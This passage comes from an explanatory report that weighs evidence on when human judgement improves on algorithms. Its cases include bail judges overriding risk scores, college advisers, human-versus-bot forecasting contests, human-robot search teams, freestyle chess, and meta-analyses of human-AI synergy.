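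On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, including nearly 70% who did no better than if they had chosen their overrides by coin toss. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, after accounting for luck.

The successful judges were hard to identify. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They were also similar in age, politics and years of experience, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement.

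The successful judges seemed to differ from the rest in how they used private information. In a survey, they gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also relied too much on facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results.

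These comparisons are suggestive at best because they rest on a tenth of the judges in one city. Still, private information was evidently not enough to improve decisions, since every judge could see the defendant and hear the case, and most made worse decisions as a result.

Experience may have made so little difference partly because judges get incomplete feedback. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime but can never learn that a jailed one would have behaved well. Kahneman and Klein's second condition for trusting intuition, practice with prompt and clear feedback, therefore holds only for decisions to release.

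Angelova and colleagues also cite mixed evidence from other professions. Hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know when the guidelines do not fit.

### What college advisers add

Universities use algorithms to identify students who may be about to drop out. An adviser then has to decide how to help them, which takes more than a prediction. A student who is failing because of a night job needs different help from one who has chosen the wrong subject, even if their grades are identical.

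In a trial of this approach, Georgia State University assigned 520 students to specially trained advisers who used automatic warnings and regularly reviewed each student's degree plan. Another 517 students received ordinary advice. After six years, the graduation rate was 7% higher in the first group. Georgia State was the only one of the 11 universities in the trial with clear benefits, so the software and the general approach cannot have been enough by themselves.

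In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that the advisers' judgement had contributed. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings over four years and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting career counselling. The researchers adapted Alur and colleagues' independence test to check whether help was related to later results among students with similar records.

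Five kinds of help passed the test. Twenty independent tests at the same threshold would produce about one false positive on average, and more if each kind of help is checked against several outcomes. From the five that passed, Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted", meaning that advisers had used information outside the data to choose whom to help. The advisers' notes support this, because they mention money problems, family circumstances and career plans.

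A student's success is only plausibly evidence of the adviser's good judgement. Suppose two students have the same record, and the adviser sends only one to the financial aid office. That student graduates and the other does not. The adviser may have learned that the student had just lost her job and picked the one who needed the money. Or the money might have helped either of them, and the adviser chose at random. Or the adviser may have favoured a student who was going to graduate anyway.

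Schechtman and colleagues show that records of this kind cannot separate such explanations by themselves, however many students they cover. The randomised trial does not separate them either, because it compared the whole programme with ordinary advice. To isolate the effect of the advisers' discretion, the university would have had to replace some of their choices with an algorithm's, much as Zalando did with its managers' prices.

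The study is therefore good evidence that advisers acted on facts the algorithm lacked, but much weaker evidence that students did better as a result.

### Forecasting world events

Elections, wars and company announcements are uncertain in Cummings's sense, and there are rarely enough similar cases to learn a formula from. If people keep their advantage where uncertainty is high, they should keep it when forecasting these events. Forecasting contests also avoid one problem with overrides, because everyone is expected to answer the same questions, including those on which they have no special insight.

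Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run contests between AI systems and professional forecasters since 2024. Typical questions from early 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. That season, Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with the ten best bots on 99 questions. It picked the bots by their results on other questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. For yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

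A bot in these contests is usually a program built around one or more language models. Metaculus's own bots first collect news about the question. The model then has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario leading to each answer. Its instructions include a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The bot that won the spring contest ran several kinds of search at once and combined repeated forecasts.

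The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is

100 × ln(*b* / *p*),

where *b* is the bots' probability for the actual outcome, *p* is the professionals', and ln is the natural logarithm. If the bots say there is a 60% chance of an event and the professionals say 75%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. If it does not happen, the bots had given that outcome 40% and the professionals 25%, so the bots score +47. The scoring thus punishes confident mistakes heavily.

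| Season | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome a probability of 50% and the professionals gave it 61%. They would score −0.26 if the professionals gave it 50.1%. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that, if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would appear by chance about 94% of the time. The four best individual forecasters that season were still people. A year earlier, the professionals had been clearly ahead as a team.

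The professionals' remaining strength seems to be consistency. In the spring they outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin.

A second contest, the Metaculus Cup, ranks people and AI systems together. In the spring of 2026, the best AI system came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that a bot was leading the summer contest on 20 August, with two people behind it. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thought they were close. When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

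The Cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison because whoever finishes first has probably been lucky as well as skilful. A season has only about fifty questions (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*), and 1,130 people entered in the spring (*AI forecasting in 2026*). But luck alone would rarely put several AI systems near the top, and they held five of the top ten places in August.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion using a separate benchmark, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. But the institute had last collected their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison with newer AI systems was indirect.

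In *Not So Fast*, the forecasting company Good Judgment disputed the claim. It argued that superforecasters are disciplined enough not to overreact to striking news, while an AI system that follows market prices will change its forecast whenever prices move. The weaker bail judges show how much harm such overreaction can do, so the discipline to avoid it is valuable. But Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It also relied on Metaculus's reports that professionals were winning "by a large margin", which the later spring and summer results do not support.

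Its objection about time is stronger. Contest questions have to resolve within months to be scored, so people might still do better at longer range. That would need evidence, though, because Tetlock's long-term forecasters did so poorly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out another gap. A government choosing a policy wants to know what will happen if it acts, and it is not yet clear how well AI systems answer such conditional questions.

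Even with these limits, the results count against the broad claim that people outperform machines wherever uncertainty is high. They are also consistent with the car parts trial, where buyers could get private information by phoning a supplier. Professional forecasters have no comparable source and mostly read the same news as the bots, so they had little unique advantage once the bots could reason about that news well. The contests do not involve perception or split-second action, so they provide no evidence about pilots or drivers.

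Forecasts of company earnings may be going the same way. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, tried a system from the start-up Samaya that was more accurate than analysts' estimates 40 times out of 50. Tossing a coin would do that well only about once in 84,000 attempts. However, companies report earnings above analysts' estimates more often than below them, so a system could win many of these comparisons just by guessing a little higher than the analysts.

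### Conditions for a useful override

People who could override an algorithm gained most when they knew a relevant fact that it lacked and habitually ignored facts that only seemed relevant. Uncertainty creates opportunities to use facts the algorithm lacks, but people still need to know them. The bail judges' decisions show that ignoring seemingly relevant facts is harder than having relevant ones.

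The first five rows of the table describe decisions in which people chose to step in. If an employer responded to the good results by requiring more overrides, staff would have to act in cases they had so far left alone, where they probably have less to add.

| Setting | What people could do | Result | Condition that seems to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | Planners changed the software's forecast | More accurate at three of four companies, mainly through large or downward changes | Planners knew of a coming event, but optimism spoiled many upward changes |
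| Car parts | Buyers kept products that a tool had flagged for removal | Profitability 5.77% lower overall, but more than 23% higher for new products | New products had no sales history, and suppliers could tell buyers about early demand |
| Online fashion | Managers lowered the algorithm's price | No clear effect on profit overall, but the better half of overrides raised it | The company's forecast also favoured the manager's price, which the algorithm's safety limits may have ruled out |
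| Bail | Judges released or detained against the recommendation | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better | The better judges used relevant private information and filtered out noise |
| College advice | Advisers chose what help to give each student | About two in three interventions plausibly used outside information, with no proof that this improved results | Students told advisers things that the university's data did not contain |
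| World events | Professionals made forecasts separately from the bots | The professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question to 0.26 | Both sides worked mostly from public information |

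## When does a person with a machine beat either alone?

Overriding an algorithm is only one way to combine a person with a machine. Cummings claimed more broadly in 2014 that people and computers working as a team are "far more powerful than either alone, especially under uncertainty". In one of her two examples, an operator guided several search robots. In the other, two amateurs won a chess tournament with the help of three computers.

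A team can be better in two senses. Augmentation means a person with a machine does better than the person alone. Synergy means the pair does better than either alone. A weak player who copies the moves of a strong chess program gets augmentation but not synergy, because the program would have played just as well without the player. Cummings's claim is about synergy, which is much harder to achieve.

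### Guiding a team of search robots

The robot example comes from a 2012 experiment by Cummings, How and colleagues, reported in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles: a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. The task was to find an unknown number of moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

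The operator chose where to search, identified each target and approved any weapon launch. The vehicles then divided the tasks in a kind of auction, with each one bidding according to how much a task would improve its own plan. Software also planned the routes, but only four waypoints ahead, because the calculation grew so quickly with distance. An operator who noticed an unsearched corner of the map could add a search there, and the vehicles would rearrange their tasks to cover it.

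For comparison, a "perfectly obedient" operator stood in for automation working alone, approving every plan the software proposed and never adding a search. The software offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

| Measure | Gain from an operator who sometimes changed the plan |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every interval |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more at the shorter intervals, but no clear gain at 120 seconds |
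| Keeping track of known targets | No measurable gain |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No gain |

This pattern fits Cummings's model well. People helped with deciding where to look and when to look again, but not with rapid calculation or following a fixed procedure.

The 50% figure is much less certain. The analysis included only nine of the 31 participants, those who reviewed new plans when the software prompted them. These nine had also performed significantly better than the other 22, who ignored the prompts or followed them only sometimes. The result therefore shows what a capable and cooperative operator can add. An organisation staffing a control room would also need to know how the other 22 compared with the obedient operator.

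Some of the gain in area searched may have come from the software replanning too often. It covered more ground when it had longer between plans, and with 120 seconds between them it matched the nine operators. Engineers could have lengthened the interval without adding an operator. The advantage in targets found did not disappear in the same way, so it is better evidence of human judgement.

The vehicles were simulated and each session lasted ten minutes, although Cummings later described the setting as "real-world". Nobody directed the four vehicles without the planning software, so the experiment compared the team only with the software working alone.

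In a later study with real robots, *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) sent three or four robots at a time around an outdoor course in Brisbane to look for ropes, helmets, drills and a mannequin representing a survivor. An expert operator could direct the robots in six of the 12 missions. In the other six, the operator could only confirm what the robots found, which was still necessary because the recognition software gave too many false alarms to work unchecked.

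The robots found 90 of 96 objects (94%) with an operator directing them and 81 (84%) without. Most of the difference came from one pair of missions, on a course where a new obstacle had left only a narrow gap. The robots got stuck there and found seven objects alone, compared with 14 under direction. In each of the other five pairs, they found at most three more objects with an operator than without.

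This is some of the best support for Cummings, because the operator added little in routine conditions and a lot when the robots met something they could not handle. But the evidence comes from only two operators, each with about 100 hours of experience, and largely from one obstacle. The operators also said that in an earlier cave run they took over because they did not trust the robots, then rolled them over and damaged the hardware.

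### Amateurs, grandmasters and chess engines

Cummings's chess example is the 2005 PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament, an online event in which players could use any help they liked. As she tells it, "two novices with three computers" beat the Hydra chess computer and grandmasters who each had a single computer.

According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen from New Hampshire won the tournament with modest ratings of 1685 and 1398. In the final they beat a grandmaster, Vladimir Dobrov, by 2.5 to 1.5. Dobrov had the help of a strong human colleague and computers, rather than just a single machine.

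Hydra had two entries in the tournament. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that a 16-processor version played without human help and came 24th in the main section. A 32-processor version had human help and came 16th, though its operators had installed new software two days before the event and had not fully tested it. Hydra's failure was therefore partly that of a human-machine team.

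Calling the winners "novices" is also misleading. Stephen had played more than 10,000 games between engines on the tournament's server. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the two winners said they usually picked up to three moves, split the analysis between themselves and compared different engines' evaluations of each line. In the decisive game they played an opening that Stephen had tested hundreds of times, and at one point they rejected the move that nearly all the engines ranked first. They were weak chess players but experts at using chess engines, with the varied practice and quick feedback that expertise requires.

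They said the engines' main weakness was the "horizon effect", in which an engine searches a limited number of moves ahead and misses what lies beyond. The robots' planning software was similarly limited and could plan only four waypoints ahead. In both of Cummings's examples, people supplied long-range direction to a machine that was excellent at short-range calculation.

In 2005, a good chess player with an engine usually beat an engine alone. Six of the eight quarter-finalists in that year's PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament were titled players with computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). The only machine to get that far without human help lost heavily to a grandmaster with a less powerful computer.

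That advantage soon became less reliable. A team relying on Hydra won the next tournament, in April 2006, and an engine called Rybka came third playing alone. Nickel (2006), in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, reported that the organisers would probably allow more time per game so that people could play "a more constructive role". In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first among 112 entrants in the main stage of another event (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). But it came sixth in the final, which Rybka's creator won with his engine and his wife, an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

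In correspondence chess, players may use engines freely and think about a move for days, so people have far more time to contribute. According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player could still win a strong event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, because the engines on sale were too weak to matter much. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2025) counted 126 draws among the 136 games of the world championship final that ended in August 2025, and the other ten games were wins only because one of the players had died. Ten players shared the title.

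Every finalist had access to engines, so the final is not a direct test of human-engine teams against engines playing alone. Still, if some finalists could reliably improve on their engines' moves, they should have beaten at least a few of the others. Any improvement they made was too small to turn a draw into a win.

Jon Edwards, an earlier world champion, disagrees that the best computer simply wins. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) says his new opening ideas and long-term plans were "human inspired" and that he used computers to check them. He thinks engines still plan poorly when the pawn structure is fixed, the same weakness the 2005 winners exploited. He may be right about his own games, but the 2025 final suggests this weakness no longer decides many games at the top.

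Chess also cannot support the last part of Cummings's claim, because both players see the whole board and, as she acknowledged, the game arguably involves little uncertainty. Chess does show that synergy can be temporary, since a person who makes up for a particular weakness in a machine stops adding much once engineers fix that weakness.

### Measuring augmentation and synergy

Two examples cannot show how teams usually perform. A meta-analysis of many experiments can do this better, but one experiment may measure accuracy and another the time taken. Researchers therefore convert each result into a standardised effect size. A common one is Hedges' g:

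g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S

M₁ is the team's average score, M₂ is the average it is compared with, and S is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. J is slightly less than 1 and corrects for a tendency to overestimate effects in small experiments. For two independent groups with N participants in total, J is about 1 − 3/(4N − 9). When a low score is better, as with errors, researchers reverse the sign.

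Suppose people average 70 points on a test, a machine averages 80, and people using the machine average 76. The standard deviation is 10, and the groups are large enough to ignore the small-sample correction, J.

- Augmentation compares the team with people alone: (76 − 70)/10 = +0.6.
- Synergy compares it with the machine, which is better than the people: (76 − 80)/10 = −0.4.

A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. A company that tests only whether its staff improve with AI would not find out if the AI does better without them.

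Synergy is a strict standard because it compares the team with the person or the machine, whichever did better alone. Researchers identify the better performer after seeing the results, but an employer often has to choose in advance. When the person and the machine are about equally good, picking the one with the higher average also tends to pick the luckier one, which makes synergy look slightly worse than it is. Where there are legal or ethical reasons to keep a person in charge, augmentation is the more useful measure, because it compares the team with the person alone.

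### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In October 2026 the same researchers released *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new.

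| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Augmentation (95% confidence interval) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

People benefit substantially from AI. If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of 0.53 means the average person with AI outscores about 70% of people without it. But in both analyses the team did worse, on average, than the better of its two members working alone, which contradicts Cummings's claim as a general statement about teams.

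The confidence intervals of the two synergy figures overlap, so the figures do not show that teams have got worse. The newer figure is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, because the rest lack a measurement of the AI working alone. Experiments that include this measurement may differ from those that don't.

The update also has an unusual weakness, because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, which they describe as only a sanity check. The agents included only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so few of the experiments can have used the models available in late 2026. Small studies also seemed to report larger augmentation effects, so the 0.53 estimate may be somewhat too high.

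Results varied widely between experiments, and more than 90% of the variation in both analyses reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. A manager therefore can't use the averages to predict how a particular team will do, and needs to know what distinguishes the teams that succeed.

### Who is better alone, and who does what

In the 2024 analysis, the clearest difference depended on which member was better alone. When people were better, the team beat both members, with a synergy of +0.46. When the AI was better, synergy was −0.54. One group of researchers had run experiments with the same design, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI on different tasks, including these two:

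| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People did better with the AI's help on both tasks. On the bird task, the team also beat both the person and the AI working alone by a clear margin, but the AI alone did better than the team on the review task.

Synergy also varied with the type of task. It was −0.27 when participants chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the second figure was not clearly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that creative work combines ideas, which people may supply, with routine filling-in, which AI can do. The 2026 update still found negative synergy overall, although this reasoning had made generative AI look promising.

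The update also found that people gained more when they and the AI did separate parts of the job. Synergy was higher in these experiments too (p = 0.031), though that could mean a smaller loss rather than a gain. The 2024 analysis could not settle this because only three of its 106 experiments assigned sub-tasks in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

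Cummings recommends dividing the work between the person and the machine. The robot experiment followed her approach closely, with the operator choosing where to search and the software choosing the routes. But in most decision experiments, the AI and the person each do the entire task, and the person then chooses between the two answers. This duplicates the work and makes little use of either's strengths.

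The finding about who is better alone only partly supports her. It supports letting people lead where they do the job better, but it also suggests that adding a person to a task a machine does better usually lowers performance. As machines improve, more tasks will fall into that category, as chess seems to have done.

None of these findings establishes cause, because nobody randomly assigned the experiments to have divided or undivided work. Researchers who divide a task may have studied it more carefully, chosen one that splits easily, or recruited more skilled participants, and any of these could improve the result. The 2026 update also tested many features of the experiments one at a time, so a p-value of 0.031 for one of them is modest evidence. A proper test would give similar people the same task and the same AI, and randomly vary only how the person and the AI divide the work.

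### Do laboratory tasks contain enough uncertainty?

Cummings could reply that these experiments leave out the conditions in which people are most useful. About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from choices among fixed options, and the person and the AI often worked from the same information. Someone identifying a bird from a picture may be unsure of the answer, but the picture does not change, the possible answers are all listed and nothing outside the picture matters. None of these three conditions holds for an operator searching for moving targets or a pilot with a failing engine.

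The participants were rarely experts in her sense either. Some were doctors, but others were students or people paid to do small tasks online. In the update, these online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did.

The 2024 analysis included only experiments that measured the person and the AI separately, so it left out jobs that only the two together can do. Teams should look best on such jobs, which might include controlling four vehicles at once.

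These are good reasons not to apply the averages to a cockpit or a control room, but the averages still do not support Cummings's claim that teams do especially well under uncertainty. Neither analysis reports whether synergy rises with uncertainty, so the claim remains largely untested. The robot studies provide some evidence for it, while the field studies of overrides, in which people often had information that the algorithm lacked, gave mixed results.

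A better test would give the same team the same task at several levels of uncertainty. Robinson and colleagues came close to this by chance when they added an obstacle to their course. Researchers could do it deliberately, for example by blocking routes or switching off sensors at random and measuring whether the operator's contribution grows.

### Why teams lose

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. The person can err by following the AI when it is wrong (over-reliance) or overruling it when it is right (under-reliance). In long, uneventful tasks, the person may also stop paying attention.

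The review and bird examples show how much depends on choosing well. The following calculation assumes that people and the AI make mistakes independently, which is probably not exactly true.

The person and the AI would both be right on 40% of the hotel reviews (0.55 × 0.73). They would disagree on about 48%, and the AI would be right in 69% of those disagreements. The team's actual accuracy was 69%, so people must have settled only about 60% of the disagreements correctly. They would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

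In the bird task, only one of the person and the AI would be right in about 36% of cases. If people always trusted themselves, they would get 61% of these cases right. The team's 90% accuracy implies that they got about 86% of them right, so they must often have recognised when the AI was right.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. This would explain why a person with a machine beats either alone mainly when the person alone outperforms the machine alone. It also fits Kahneman and Klein's view that noticing an abnormal case is a sign of expertise.

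The review team could have done much better. Under the same assumption, at least one member would be right about 88% of the time, so the team usually had the right answer available but lost accuracy in the final choice. One remedy is to take that choice away from the person. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) report in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that researchers have often found synergy when people and AI judge a case independently and a statistical formula combines their answers.

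People also misjudge how much they need to intervene, and even a skilled person will sometimes step in for reasons unrelated to what the machine is doing. In the 2012 robot experiment, 22 of the 31 participants ignored the automation's plans at least some of the time. One of Robinson and colleagues' operators admitted to wanting to intervene more often on a day when they were in a bad mood and having robot trouble.

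### Learning from outcomes

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger and colleagues re-examined how the experiments were run in all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. Participants typically judged 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and nobody told them the right answer after each case. Only ten of the papers included this feedback.

The reanalysis, first posted in December 2025, compared experiments with and without feedback. It also looked separately at experiments where the AI explained its advice.

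| Experiments | Effect sizes | Synergy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. If a program labels a review fake and gives too many superlatives as the reason, a participant who never learns whether the review was fake can judge only whether the reason sounds sensible. With feedback, the participant might notice after 20 reviews that the program is usually wrong when it gives this reason, and could then use the explanation to decide when to overrule the program.

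The evidence for this is still thin. Both intervals for feedback include zero, and only 24 effect sizes come from experiments that combined it with explanations. No experiment randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Most experiments also reported average performance over the session, which could hide improvement towards the end.

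Feedback might also just teach people to defer. In case-by-case data from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals about it. Deferring would eliminate the losses on the hotel reviews, but a person who always follows the AI only matches its performance. To achieve synergy, people have to learn when not to follow it.

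Outside the laboratory, operators often get incomplete feedback, as the bail judges did, because an operator who intervenes does not see how the mission would have ended otherwise. Robinson and colleagues' operators had an unusual chance to compare, because they directed the robots around a course and then watched them search it alone. Afterwards they trusted the robots more and expected to intervene less, but still identified places, such as narrow gaps, where the robots needed help. Other organisations could offer a similar comparison by sometimes letting the machine finish a task when the operator wants to step in, using a simulator where mistakes would be dangerous.
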